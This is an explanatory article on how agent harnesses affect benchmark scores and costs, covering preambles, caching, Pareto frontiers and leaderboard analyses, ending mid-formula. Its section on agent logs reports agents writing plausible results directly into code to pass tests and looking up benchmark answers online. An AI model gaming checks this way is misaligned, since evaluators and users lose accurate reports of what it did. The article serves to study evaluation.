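# Benchmarking agent harnesses: how the software around a language model changes scores and costs

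## What a harness does, and why a score belongs to a model and a harness together

A language model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a file or run a program on its own. An AI agent is a language model inside a harness, the software that turns the model's text into actions and sends the results back as more text. The harness also supplies instructions and tools, controls what text the model receives at each step, and determines when the work is over. Claude Code, made by Anthropic, and Codex, made by OpenAI, are two widely used harnesses for programming. A user can often change the model without changing the harness.

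Many researchers call the same software a "scaffold", and people use the two words loosely enough that Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a guide to them, *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026). More confusingly, "harness" also names the programs that run benchmarks. For example, lm-evaluation-harness, one of the popular benchmarking libraries that the research group Epoch AI compares, has nothing to do with agents' tools or memory. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes an "agent harness" from an "evaluation harness". Below, "harness" always means the software around the model, and "evaluation framework" means the software that hands out the tasks and grades the results.

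### One bug fix, step by step

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a bug that let usernames end with a line break. The pattern that checked usernames ended in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. The fix replaced `$` with `\Z` in a file called validators.py. The bug is now a benchmark task, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints the issue and its fix. An agent attempting the task receives the text of the issue and a copy of Django from before the fix.

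The harness first assembles the context, which is everything the model will see. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, lists what Codex includes: general instructions (some of them specific to one model), tool definitions, rules on file permissions and network access, any standing instructions from the user, the current directory, and finally the request itself. Providers measure context in tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The system prompt and tool definitions, which are sent with every call, form the preamble. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, measured it at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode (an open-source competitor) and 800 in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent. The same model could therefore start on the username bug with a preamble about twenty times as long in one harness as in another. The harness's developers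 also decide what the preamble says, such as whether it tells the model to reproduce a bug before editing anything.

The model's reply is either a final message or a tool call, which is a request in a set format for some action, such as searching the code for "UsernameValidator". The author of the harness has already chosen which tools to offer. Claude Code has separate tools for searching, reading and editing files, while mini-SWE-agent has only bash, the ordinary command line, so the model must do everything by writing commands. Harnesses also differ in how they read the reply. Version 1 of mini-SWE-agent picked the command out of the model's plain text, while version 2 uses the model's built-in format for tool calls. The maintainers of SWE-bench, the benchmark family this task comes from, warn that results from the two versions are not necessarily comparable. The limit on the length of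 one reply can also matter, because Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a reply hits the limit and OpenCode does not.

Next the harness executes the call. Codex runs its shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer. mini-SWE-agent starts a new process for each command, so changing directory in one command doesn't affect the next. In Claude Code's manual mode, a person approves each file edit and shell command, so an unattended test needs a looser setting. Time limits also apply at this step, and if the harness stops a slow test suite before it finishes, the model doesn't get the result.

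The harness then appends the output to the context and calls the model again. For the username bug, the model might use a few rounds to find validators.py, read it, change the pattern and run the tests. A full test log can be very long, and the harness may pass on all or only part of it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that the model keeps no memory of its own between calls. If the harness drops an error message, the model can recover it only by running the command again.

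This lack of memory is also why agents consume so many tokens: each call carries the conversation so far. With a preamble of *P* tokens and *d* new tokens per step, *n* calls send roughly

*nP* + *d* · *n*(*n* − 1)/2

tokens of input. Take 50 calls that each add 1,000 tokens. The growing history accounts for 1,225,000 tokens whatever the harness. The preamble adds 830,000 more at Claude Code's size and 40,000 at mini-SWE-agent's.

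Caching can lower the bill when a prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as an earlier one, because the provider can reuse its earlier computation and charge less for those tokens, called cached input. The discount varies by model. Liu and Han give the price of a cached token as 0.287 of the full price for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.033 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. A harness can lose the discount by accident. Bolin describes a bug in Codex that put some tools in an inconsistent order, so the beginnings of the prompts no longer matched.

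The conversation history can't grow forever, because every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting both input and output. Fixing the username bug would probably never come near that limit, but a hard task with over a hundred steps may. Codex and Claude Code deal with this through compaction, which means replacing the conversation with a shorter version and continuing from there. It matters when they do this and what they keep. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early on. mini-SWE-agent never trims the conversation, so an attempt ends when the conversation outgrows the window.

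The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call. A simple harness will therefore stop if the model edits validators.py and declares the job finished without running a test. A stricter harness could require a test run first or make a second attempt. Limits on steps and time can also end the work early. In their experiments, Liu and Han counted attempts that hit such a limit like any others, and most of those attempts failed.

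The evaluation framework then runs tests that the model has not seen. In SWE-bench, one group of tests fails on the original code and should pass once the bug is fixed, while a second group already passes and should still pass afterward. The attempt succeeds only if every test in both groups passes, whatever the agent claims in its closing message. This method is objective, but its accuracy depends on the tests. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

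### Minimal harnesses and full products

mini-SWE-agent is the usual example of a harness with almost nothing in it. The Princeton and Stanford team behind SWE-bench wrote it, and the agent itself takes up about 100 lines of Python. In 2024 the same team had put much of its effort into special tools and interfaces for an earlier agent, SWE-agent. The project page of mini-SWE-agent explains that more capable models no longer need most of that, and reports a score above 74% on SWE-bench Verified with the bare version. The developers want the model, and not the software around it, to be the thing under test. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent for its "bash only" ranking, where every model gets the same shell and the same simple loop.

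Claude Code, at the other end of the range, has tools for files and commands, and it can also search the web, keep notes between sessions, save copies of files so that a user can undo changes, and hand parts of a job to subagents, which work in their own context windows and return a summary. Codex, OpenAI's counterpart, has public source code and uses one harness for its terminal, cloud and code-editor versions. OpenCode is broadly similar to Claude Code, with dedicated file tools, a long system prompt and automatic compaction. Much of what these products contain is there for a person who can interrupt, correct and approve the agent's work, so a benchmark that runs without a person never uses those parts.

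Epoch AI recommends different harnesses for different purposes. It considers a standard harness such as mini-SWE-agent usually enough for comparing models. It says evaluators who want to find out what AI can do at its best need the leading products, though these make results harder to reproduce and take more engineering effort.

### The common benchmarks

Three benchmarks come up again and again in research on harnesses.

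SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects, which software engineers screened for clarity and solvability. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, partly because of the faulty tests and partly because the models it examined could reproduce some of the solutions from memory. (Gemini 3 Flash, given only the identification number of the username task, produced the text of the issue and the exact fix.)

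*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng and Da, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,865 problems from 41 code repositories. Many of the problems need changes across several files and could take a professional hours or days. The public part has 731 tasks. OpenAI first recommended the benchmark as the replacement for Verified, then withdrew the recommendation because it estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken (*Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*).

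Terminal-Bench tests how well agents do command-line work, such as compiling software, training models and configuring systems. Version 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with an instruction, a prepared environment, a set of tests and a reference solution, and its makers released it with Terminus 2, a harness that works with any model (*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, 2026). In May 2026 the Terminal-Bench team repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the repaired benchmark as version 2.1. Claude Code with the model Opus 4.6 gained 12.1% from the repairs, although neither the harness nor the model had changed, so a score means little without its version number. The benchmark has since reached version 4.0, which drops tasks that the newest models always solve and allows eight hours per task.

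### What a score can answer

The score depends on both the model and the harness, because the loop needs both. Zhang and colleagues write it as B(M, H), the result of running model M in harness H on benchmark B. The notation deliberately leaves out the settings, the version of the benchmark and the company serving the model, all of which can change the score. It also leaves out chance, though the same pair may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. But it does include the benchmark and the harness, which are both missing from the common statement that a model "scores 80%".

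People may use benchmark scores to learn which model is better, which harness is better, or which pair to use. Four entries from mid-2026 on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard show how these questions differ.

| Model | In its own vendor's harness | In Terminus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex) | 78.2% |
| Claude 5 Fable | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% |

Comparing the models requires holding the harness fixed. In Terminus 2, Fable scores 2.2 percentage points higher than GPT-5.5. This result applies only to Terminus 2, since another harness may suit one of the models better. When each model runs in its vendor's own product, GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3 points. The leaderboard gives these scores margins of about two points either way, so neither ordering is secure, but the method of comparison would be the same with exact scores.

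To compare harnesses, one holds the model fixed and reads across a row. GPT-5.5 scores 5.2 points higher in Codex than in Terminus 2, and Fable 2.7 points higher in Claude Code than in Terminus 2. Neither row compares Codex with Claude Code, which would take one model running in both. And a result for one model need not hold for the next. For two models and two harnesses, the test is whether

[B(M₁, H₁) − B(M₁, H₂)] − [B(M₂, H₁) − B(M₂, H₂)]

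is zero. If it is, switching harness does as much for one model as for the other. If it is far from zero, there is an interaction, a part of the result that belongs to a particular pairing, and a large enough interaction leaves no general answer to the question of which harness is better.

Somebody choosing a tool has an easier problem, because they do not need to know how much the model and the harness each contributed to a score. They can compare pairs of model and harness directly, provided that the benchmark resembles their own work and that they also count the cost.

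Researchers disagree about how much the harness matters. Zhang and colleagues hold that on long tasks, among models of similar strength, the harness often matters more than the model, because a model acts only on the information the harness gives it and recovers from errors only through the harness's feedback. Epoch AI, writing about SWE-bench Verified, calls the choice of harness the biggest single influence on performance. Others think the harness mostly affects cost. Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses and found that switching harnesses generally changed about as many outcomes as repeating a run with the same harness, while the cost on one model differed three- to fourfold. The exceptions favoured different harnesses on different models, so Liu and Han also conclude that nobody can say which harness is better without naming the model. Zhang and colleagues similarly regard a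 score as well defined only when it describes the whole agent.

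## How a cost–quality frontier is calculated

A cost–quality frontier is the set of configurations worth considering when both cost and pass rate matter. It excludes every configuration that another beats on one measure and at least equals on the other. The general term is Pareto frontier, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, and engineers used the idea long before anyone applied it to AI agents.

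### Why cost got its own axis

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for using a cost–quality frontier to evaluate agents. Its starting point was that a developer can raise an agent's accuracy simply by calling the model more often. A model's answers vary from call to call, so if a task comes with a few example tests, a program can keep calling the model until an answer passes them. AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, went from close to 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries, and to over 30% with a million. Because more calls cost more, ranking agents by accuracy alone tends to favor whoever spends the most.

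Kapoor and colleagues reran three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems. LDB debugs the model's code by following its execution, LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions, and Reflexion has the model comment on its failure before trying again. They compared these agents with three baselines of their own. "Retry" calls the same model up to five times if the example tests fail. "Warming" does the same while gradually raising the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. "Escalation" starts with a cheap model and switches to a more expensive one after each failure. The table gives averages over five runs, at April 2024 prices.

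| Agent | Accuracy | Cost of all 164 problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, no agent | 73.9% | $0.05 |
| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 |
| GPT-4, no agent | 89.6% | $1.93 |
| Warming (GPT-4) | 93.2% | $2.45 |
| Retry (GPT-4) | 92.0% | $2.51 |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 |

Warming scored within 0.1 percentage points of LDB and cost less than 40% as much. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and scored lower. None of the three agents' papers had reported cost as a main result, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no paper that had compared its agent with baselines like these. They concluded that evaluators should control for cost even if they don't care about money, because otherwise they can't tell whether a high score comes from a clever design or from many attempts.

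HumanEval suits retrying unusually well because its problems are short and come with example tests. The paper acknowledges that planning and reflection might still be worth their cost on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. Kapoor and colleagues' 2025 journal version is milder on this point than the preprint. It adds that OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, beats GPT-4o with retries and reflection even at equal computing cost.

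### The cost of a trial

Qian, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ParetoSaddler*, a method for improving harnesses automatically, write the cost of a trial as a sum over its model calls. In simpler notation,

*c* = Σⱼ (*f* · *F*ⱼ + *k* · *K*ⱼ + *o* · *O*ⱼ)

where call *j* sends *F*ⱼ fresh input tokens and *K*ⱼ cached ones and returns *O*ⱼ tokens of output, and *f*, *k* and *o* are the prices per token. Some providers also charge for storing tokens in the cache, so *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) adds a fourth term for cache writes.

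The cost of a trial depends heavily on how much of the harness's input is cached. *Zero2Repo* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build code repositories from scratch, lists Gemini 4 Argon at $2 per million fresh input tokens, $0.10 per million cached tokens and $10 per million output tokens. The trial from the previous section has 50 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, and we assume here that the model writes 200 of each thousand. With Claude Code's preamble of 16,600 tokens, the calls send about 2.06 million input tokens in total, and the trial costs $4.21 without caching. If the provider finds every repeated token in its cache, only 65,600 input tokens are fresh and the trial costs $0.43. With mini-SWE-agent's preamble of 800 tokens, the trial costs $2.63 without caching and $0.32 with it. The longer preamble therefore adds $1.58 without caching and $0.11 with it.

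Accurate token counts and costs can be hard to obtain. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) obtained separate input and output counts for two harnesses, but only a combined total for a third, Goose, which isn't enough to calculate an exact cost. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a benchmark of programming inside a game engine, leaves Gemini out of its cost comparison because the Gemini harness records neither cost nor tokens. *Zero2Repo* reports that for four of the 18 configurations on its leaderboard, the published total doesn't match the sum of the costs per task.

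One trial is a poor estimate of a configuration's cost or quality. Qian and colleagues ran 20 tasks six times each with nothing changed, and measured the spread of the results for each task as a share of their mean. On average the spread was 18.8% for quality and 25.6% for cost. They therefore repeat every task and average in two steps. For *N* tasks with *R* trials each, the cost of harness *h* is

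*C*(*h*) = (1/*N*) Σᵢ (1/*R*) Σᵣ *c*ᵢᵣ

and its quality *Q*(*h*) is the same double average, with a score between 0 and 1 in place of the cost. The order of averaging makes no difference when every task has the same number of trials. It does when an evaluator has rerun some tasks more than others, since pooling all the trials would then give those tasks extra weight.

### Dominance, in an invented example

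Harness *a* dominates harness *b* if *Q*(*a*) ≥ *Q*(*b*) and *C*(*a*) ≤ *C*(*b*), and at least one inequality is strict. The Pareto frontier is the set of harnesses that no other harness in the comparison dominates. Adding a harness to the comparison can change the frontier.

The following numbers are invented. Five harnesses run the same model on the same tasks.

| Harness | Cost per task | Pass rate | Cost per solved task |
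|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.10 | 50% | $0.20 |
| B | $0.20 | 54% | $0.37 |
| C | $0.30 | 66% | $0.45 |
| D | $0.45 | 64% | $0.70 |
| E | $0.90 | 70% | $1.29 |

C dominates D because it is cheaper and solves more. This is the only case of dominance, because each step from A to B to C to E raises both the cost and the number solved. The frontier is A, B, C and E.

The next step is to calculate the cost of each additional solved task. Moving from A to C adds $0.20 per task and raises the success rate by 16 percentage points, so each additional solved task costs $0.20 / 0.16 = $1.25. Moving from C to E adds $0.60 per task for 4 points, or $15 per additional solved task. E is therefore worth choosing over C only if a solved task is worth more than $15, even though E's average cost per solved task is just $1.29. The average is much lower because it includes all of E's successes, most of which C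 would also have achieved for a third of the price.

Cost per solved task is a popular summary, and it favours A here regardless of how much a solved task is worth. If a company earns $100 from each solved task, then on 1,000 tasks it earns $50,000 with A at a cost of $100, or $70,000 with E at a cost of $900. Choosing A would leave it $19,200 worse off.

Real data show the same pattern. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares four configurations on 300 tasks. The cheapest, which is also the least accurate, passes 65.67% at $0.102 per task, and the most accurate passes 76.67% at $0.520. The cheapest therefore costs about $0.16 per solved task, roughly a quarter of the $0.68 for the most accurate. But each additional task the most accurate configuration solves costs only about $3.80, probably far less than most software companies would pay for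 a fixed bug.

Cost per solved task is more useful when two configurations solve about the same number of tasks. In *GameEngineBench*, Claude Fable 5 at its maximum effort setting cost $42.20 per solved task and GPT-5.5 at high effort cost $7.01, with no statistically significant difference in pass rate. GPT-5.5 is the obvious choice there, unless there is another reason to prefer Fable.

### Mixing two harnesses

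B is on the frontier, but sending each task to A or C by coin toss would do better. On average, this would cost $0.20 per task, the same as B, and solve 58% of tasks, compared with 54% for B.

Sending a share α of tasks to harness *a* and the rest to harness *b* gives an expected cost of α*C*(*a*) + (1 − α)*C*(*b*), and the same formula holds for quality. The possible mixtures therefore form a straight line between the two harnesses on a chart of quality against cost. *Optimal Model Activation Policies for Inference Networks of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for any two policies, using the fact that averages add. In its proof, one policy is chosen at random and used for every task. This gives the right expected values, but an actual user would get the cost and quality of only one harness. Choosing at random for each task instead brings the user's results close to the expected values.

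The best results that mixing can achieve lie on the upper edge of the convex hull, the shape a rubber band would form if stretched around all the points. In the example, that edge runs from A to C to E, and B lies below it. An extra success costs $2.50 between A and B but only $0.83 between B and C, so anyone willing to pay for the first step should also take the second. Kapoor and colleagues draw their HumanEval frontier this way. No single entry in their table dominates GPT-4 without an agent, but they leave it off the frontier because a mixture of escalation and warming would reach about 91.2% at the same price, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%.

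Mixing two harnesses requires installing and maintaining both, and a programmer in the middle of a long session can't easily choose between them at random. B is still a reasonable option for someone who wants to adopt a single tool.

When a reliable test of success exists, running A on every task and then C only on the half that A failed is better than choosing between them by coin flip. This solves at least the 66% that C solves alone and costs about $0.10 + 0.5 × $0.30 = $0.25 per task, or somewhat more if the tasks A fails are also expensive for C. The escalation baseline works this way. On real software, however, the user often has no test that settles whether A succeeded.

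Some researchers also include the origin as a point. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) does so because a user can always decline to deploy any agent, at zero cost and with zero successes. Without the origin, the cheapest configuration is on the frontier however bad it is, unless another configuration costs the same and solves more. Suppose the example also included a harness F that costs $0.08 per task and solves 20%. No other harness dominates F, but using A on four tasks in five and skipping the fifth also costs $0.08 per task and solves 40%.

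Cost per solved task is the inverse slope of the line from the origin to a harness's point, so the harness with the lowest value is always the first corner of the hull after the origin. Minimizing this ratio therefore picks the same harness for every user, regardless of how much a success is worth to them.

### Choosing a point

The frontier shortens the list of candidates, but choosing one of them requires a preference between cost and quality. Qian and colleagues describe the usual ways to state that preference.

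A fixed weight λ combines quality and cost into a single score, *Q*(*h*) − λ*C*(*h*), and the best harness is the one with the highest score. If a solved task is worth *v* dollars and a failure does no harm, the right weight is λ = 1/*v*. At *v* = $5, harness C has the highest net value, at $3.00 per task, compared with $2.60 for E and $2.40 for A. The best choice changes from A to C at *v* = $1.25 and from C to E at *v* = $15, which are the costs per extra success calculated above.

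A quality floor selects the cheapest harness that reaches a given pass rate, and a budget cap selects the harness with the best pass rate within a given cost. Either rule can select B, as a floor of 52% or a cap of $0.25 does. A fixed weight never selects B, because B is below the hull. Users who can mix harnesses can reach 52% for less with a blend of A and C, at $0.125 per task. A floor can also be expensive when the next harness costs much more. For example, a floor of 67% rules out C by one percentage point and triples the cost to $0.90.

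*Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) tested how much a fixed weight misses by running combinations of models in different roles of an agent workflow on eight benchmarks. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, 15 combinations were on the frontier, but fixed weights could select only six of them. Those six still covered over 99.9% of the area under the full frontier. But a user with a firm budget can lose the option closest to that budget even when the area barely changes, and one of the nine omitted points was some distance from any of the six.

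### What counts as cost

The costs so far are token charges at today's prices. Kapoor and colleagues argue that dollars are the right measure for people deciding what to buy, because dollars are what they pay. For research on models, they see a case for steadier measures such as computing power, since prices change and large companies may get better terms. They ask evaluators to publish token counts along with dollar amounts so that readers can recalculate costs at current prices.

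If the five harnesses all use one model and its prices fall by half, they keep their order and C still dominates D, but an extra success from E costs $7.50 instead of $15. When the candidates use different models, a price cut on one model can change which candidates are on the frontier. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper notes that the price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release.

Even on a single model, cache discounts can make the harness that sends more tokens cost less. Suppose one harness never edits its history and sends 2 million input tokens per trial, of which 1.9 million are cached. Another keeps trimming its history and sends only 1 million, but each trim breaks the match with earlier prompts, so only half of them are cached. GLM-5.3-Flash charges 28.7% of the full price for cached tokens, which makes the two input bills almost equal. DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges 3.3%,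 so the first harness's input costs less than a third as much as the second's. Such differences in discount may help explain why the large cost gap that Liu and Han measured on one model shrinks to under 10% on some others.

The way a benchmark poses its tasks can also distort cost. NovelQA, which tests how well models answer questions about novels, asks all the questions about a book at once. Kapoor and colleagues compared giving GPT-4 the whole novel with giving it only relevant extracts. Accuracy was the same to within a tenth of a point, and the extracts cost about half as much on the benchmark. But a real reader asks one question at a time, and a model given the whole novel would have to process it again for each question. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that using extracts would then be over 20 times cheaper.

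Running a harness at several reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model thinks before it answers, gives it several points on the cost–quality plot. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* paper found that more effort did not improve quality in 21 of 36 comparisons. The savings from lower effort also depend on the harness. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* found that the same effort controls, used with the same tasks and model (Sonnet 5), cut costs much more in DeepSeek Harness than in Claude Code. A comparison at one effort setting may therefore use the best setting for one harness and the worst for another.

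Designing or tuning an agent costs money once, while running it costs money every time. *AI Agents That Matter* shows how spending more on design can reduce the running cost. On HotpotQA, Kapoor and colleagues searched automatically for prompts that were both accurate and short, using GPT-3.5. The search cost $2.71, compared with $0.03 for a standard way of choosing examples to put in the prompt, but it cut the price of answering 100 questions from $0.384 to $0.174 at similar accuracy. The break-even point is the extra design cost divided by the saving per task, here about 1,275 questions. The design cost therefore matters to someone who tunes a harness for a few dozen tasks but is negligible for a company that runs an agent millions of times.

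Trials that crash early cost little, so they lower the average cost. If a fifth of harness A's trials crashed on the first call and cost almost nothing, the rest would have to average $0.125 and pass 62.5% of the time. A bug fix that made the crashed trials behave like the others would move A to $0.125 and 62.5%, a large improvement even though its cost per task would rise by a quarter. Qian and colleagues warn that a developer who rejects every change that raises cost would throw away such fixes.

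Failures can also be expensive. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026) ran seven harnesses and five models on one software task, and the median failed trial used 181,806 input tokens, against 81,510 for the median completed one. The paper argues for computing cost over completed trials only and reporting the completion rate separately, because an average of successes and failures describes neither. That works for a single task, but on a benchmark with many tasks it would favour a harness that completes only the easy ones, since easy tasks are usually cheap. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* includes the tokens of failed trials in the total, which gives a better figure for someone who pays for every attempt.

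A frontier can also include time, since a slow agent may be cheap and still useless to a person who is waiting for it. *JIT-Agent* (2026), which trains a model to write a new harness for each task, compares harnesses on quality, time and money. One harness ranks above another only if its quality is higher, it is neither slower nor more expensive, and it is either faster or cheaper. Adding time usually puts more candidates on the frontier. If D takes two minutes per task and C takes ten, C no longer dominates D. But time is hard to measure fairly. The leaderboard project runs hundreds of trials in parallel, so its timings include delays from providers' rate limits that an ordinary user wouldn't encounter.

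In many settings the largest cost is probably the time of the person who checks the result, which benchmarks that run without a person leave out. Suppose that in the invented example somebody spends $2 worth of time checking each result. Every harness then costs $2 more per task, so which harnesses dominate others and the price of each extra success stay the same. The cost per solved task does change, to $4.20 for A, $3.48 for C and $4.14 for E, so C now has the lowest. If each failure also costs someone $10 to undo, E becomes worth buying once a success is worth $5, because each extra success also avoids a failure. People can also improve the results, so a frontier drawn from unattended trials may rank tools differently from one drawn with a user present. Kapoor and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple human feedback took GPT-4 from 0% to over 86% on a set of hard programming problems.

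### How certain is a place on the frontier?

Dominance compares averages, and small differences between averages can be due to chance. On a strict reading, the HumanEval table puts LDB on the frontier because it scores 0.1 points higher than warming, a difference of a sixth of one problem. The main text of *AI Agents That Matter* avoids this problem by requiring a significant difference, but its appendix defines the frontier using means alone.

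Resampling, also called the bootstrap, gives a fuller answer. It treats the tasks and trials at hand as a stand-in for all the tasks and trials that might have occurred:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for every harness.
2. For each drawn task, draw again from each harness's trials, keeping the cost and the result of a trial together.
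3. Recompute every harness's average cost and quality, and work out the frontier afresh.
4. Repeat thousands of times, and count how often each harness is on the frontier.

*Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) uses this two-stage procedure with 10,000 repetitions. Using the same tasks for all candidates matters because some tasks are hard for every candidate, and an unlucky draw of hard tasks should count against all of them equally. Qian and colleagues redraw only the trials, by giving them random weights. Their version addresses whether a result would hold up on the same tasks again, but addressing whether it would hold up on similar tasks requires redrawing the tasks as well.

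Suppose the five harnesses each attempt 100 tasks once, average costs hardly vary between resamples, and any two neighbouring harnesses disagree on 20 tasks. D then beats C on pass rate, and so joins the frontier, in roughly 29% of resamples. With 1,000 tasks, the figure drops to about 7%. E stays on the frontier in about 78% of resamples with 100 tasks, which is weak support for paying three times as much. A stays on the frontier in every resample, but only because it is the cheapest, so a high percentage for the cheapest harness is not evidence of quality.

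The whole frontier is usually less certain than its individual members. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) tested ways of shortening models' reasoning and resampled its results 10,000 times. On HarmBench, a safety benchmark, the two methods on the original frontier reappeared in 91.2% and 99.8% of resamples, but the exact frontier reappeared in only 30.8% because other methods near the line often joined them. On FaithEval, another benchmark, the exact frontier reappeared in 95.3%. Reporting how often each configuration appears on the frontier is therefore more informative than drawing a single line on a chart.

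When an evaluator tries many candidates, the one that scores best has probably been lucky. *PACE* (2026), a paper on teams of cooperating agents, simulated candidates that were no better than the baseline. With one candidate, a naive test wrongly found an improvement 2.4% of the time. With the best of 20 candidates, it did so 24.6% of the time, and the winner looked 6.9 points better than it was. Choosing the winner on one set of tasks and measuring it on another reduced the error rate to 2.0%.

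Resampling measures only the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) notes this limit for its own frontier of ways to divide coding work between cloud and local models, whose order was stable across 10,000 resamples. Resampling can't reveal a faulty test or an outdated price, because the same error is present in every resample.

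## What public leaderboards show

Leaderboards publish scores for many configurations on the same benchmark and contain some of the largest harness effects on record. But the evidence is observational. Whoever ran the tests chose which harness to pair with which model, possibly for cost or convenience, so a gap between two harnesses' scores can have causes other than the harnesses.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

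Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard because existing results were hard to compare. They chose nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, scientific research and customer service. Only two of these already had results for four or more of their chosen models in the same harness. They then ran 21,730 trials with nine models, which cost about $40,000, and published the results at the ICLR conference in 2026. The models are from 2025 and include GPT-5, o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all of them, so the results are now more useful for understanding harnesses than for deciding which model to buy.

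Most of the harnesses were specialised, each designed for one benchmark. Kapoor and colleagues also wrote a generalist harness that used the same prompts and tools for every task. The two types can be compared directly on two benchmarks, with 12 entries each (three of the models ran at two reasoning settings). On CORE-Bench Hard, where agents must reproduce the results of published research papers, the specialised harness scored higher in 9 of 12 cases. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task selection from SWE-bench Verified, it scored higher in 11 of 12. The generalist harness was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons, so in most of them the specialised harness scored higher but cost more.

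If the two harnesses were equally good and each comparison were a coin toss, a given harness would win at least 11 of 12 about 0.3% of the time and at least 9 of 12 about 7% of the time. The SWE-bench result is therefore hard to attribute to luck, while the CORE-Bench result is weaker evidence. Both percentages are somewhat too low, because the 12 entries share tasks and some share a model.

On Online Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, the harness SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, while Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and scored within two percentage points of it. Both the harness and the model differed, so this ninefold gap doesn't isolate the harness's effect, although Kapoor and colleagues use it to illustrate how much the harness matters. They also report that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI's models did better in SeeAct.

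On average, fewer than a third of the models reached the cost–quality frontier on each benchmark, and the most expensive run did so on only one of the nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier seven times, GPT-5 and the low-effort setting of o4-mini four times each, and DeepSeek R1 never. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, o4-mini matched GPT-5's score of 30% at about a fifth of the cost. The leaderboard draws each frontier as a convex hull from the origin, so slightly fewer models qualify than would under plain dominance.

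Counting tokens instead of dollars changes which models are on the frontier. Opus 4.1 was on the token frontier for three of the eight benchmarks it ran on, but on the dollar frontier only for CORE-Bench Hard. It cost $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5, so it could use few tokens and still be expensive. The same happens with current models. In November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta shared the frontier for cost per task, but the frontier for output tokens did not include Meta's.

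### What the logs revealed

Kapoor and colleagues also used Docent, which searches agents' logs with a language model, on 1,634 transcripts from three of the benchmarks. They checked a sample of its findings by hand.

Some of the apparent harness effect in the scores came from a fault. The official harness for TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark, included benchmark tasks among the examples in its prompt, so it would have seemed well designed from its scores alone. Kapoor and colleagues found this only after paying for the runs. They threw out the results, which left them without a third comparison between a specialised harness and the generalist one.

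Other faults lowered scores. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent hit at least one obstacle in its environment, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, though some of those tasks would have failed anyway. In AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but the harness had its own instruction to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Models sometimes followed the harness's instruction and explained why they were abstaining, and the explanation was graded as a wrong answer.

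The logs also showed that agents had not earned some of their successes. In eight cases on AssistantBench, agents found the answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their code to pass the tests. Giving an agent web search or a freer command line can therefore raise its score by making both honest work and cheating easier.

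Agents that checked their own results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark. Some of this correlation would exist even if checking did nothing, because an agent that is close to a solution has more to check than one that is far from one. The correlation alone therefore doesn't show that a harness should force every agent to check.

### Do harnesses explain more than models?

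The leaderboard kept growing after the paper, and it covered 18 models by the time *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, reanalysed its public results. Claude Opus carried out the analysis under their direction. Their main claim is that harnesses account for more of the variation in price and performance than models do.

They first converted each accuracy *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), the logit, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Going from 94% to 95% counts for almost five times as much as going from 50% to 51%. They then fitted a baseline regression:

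logit(*p*) = *a* + *b* · log(cost) + (a constant for each benchmark) + error

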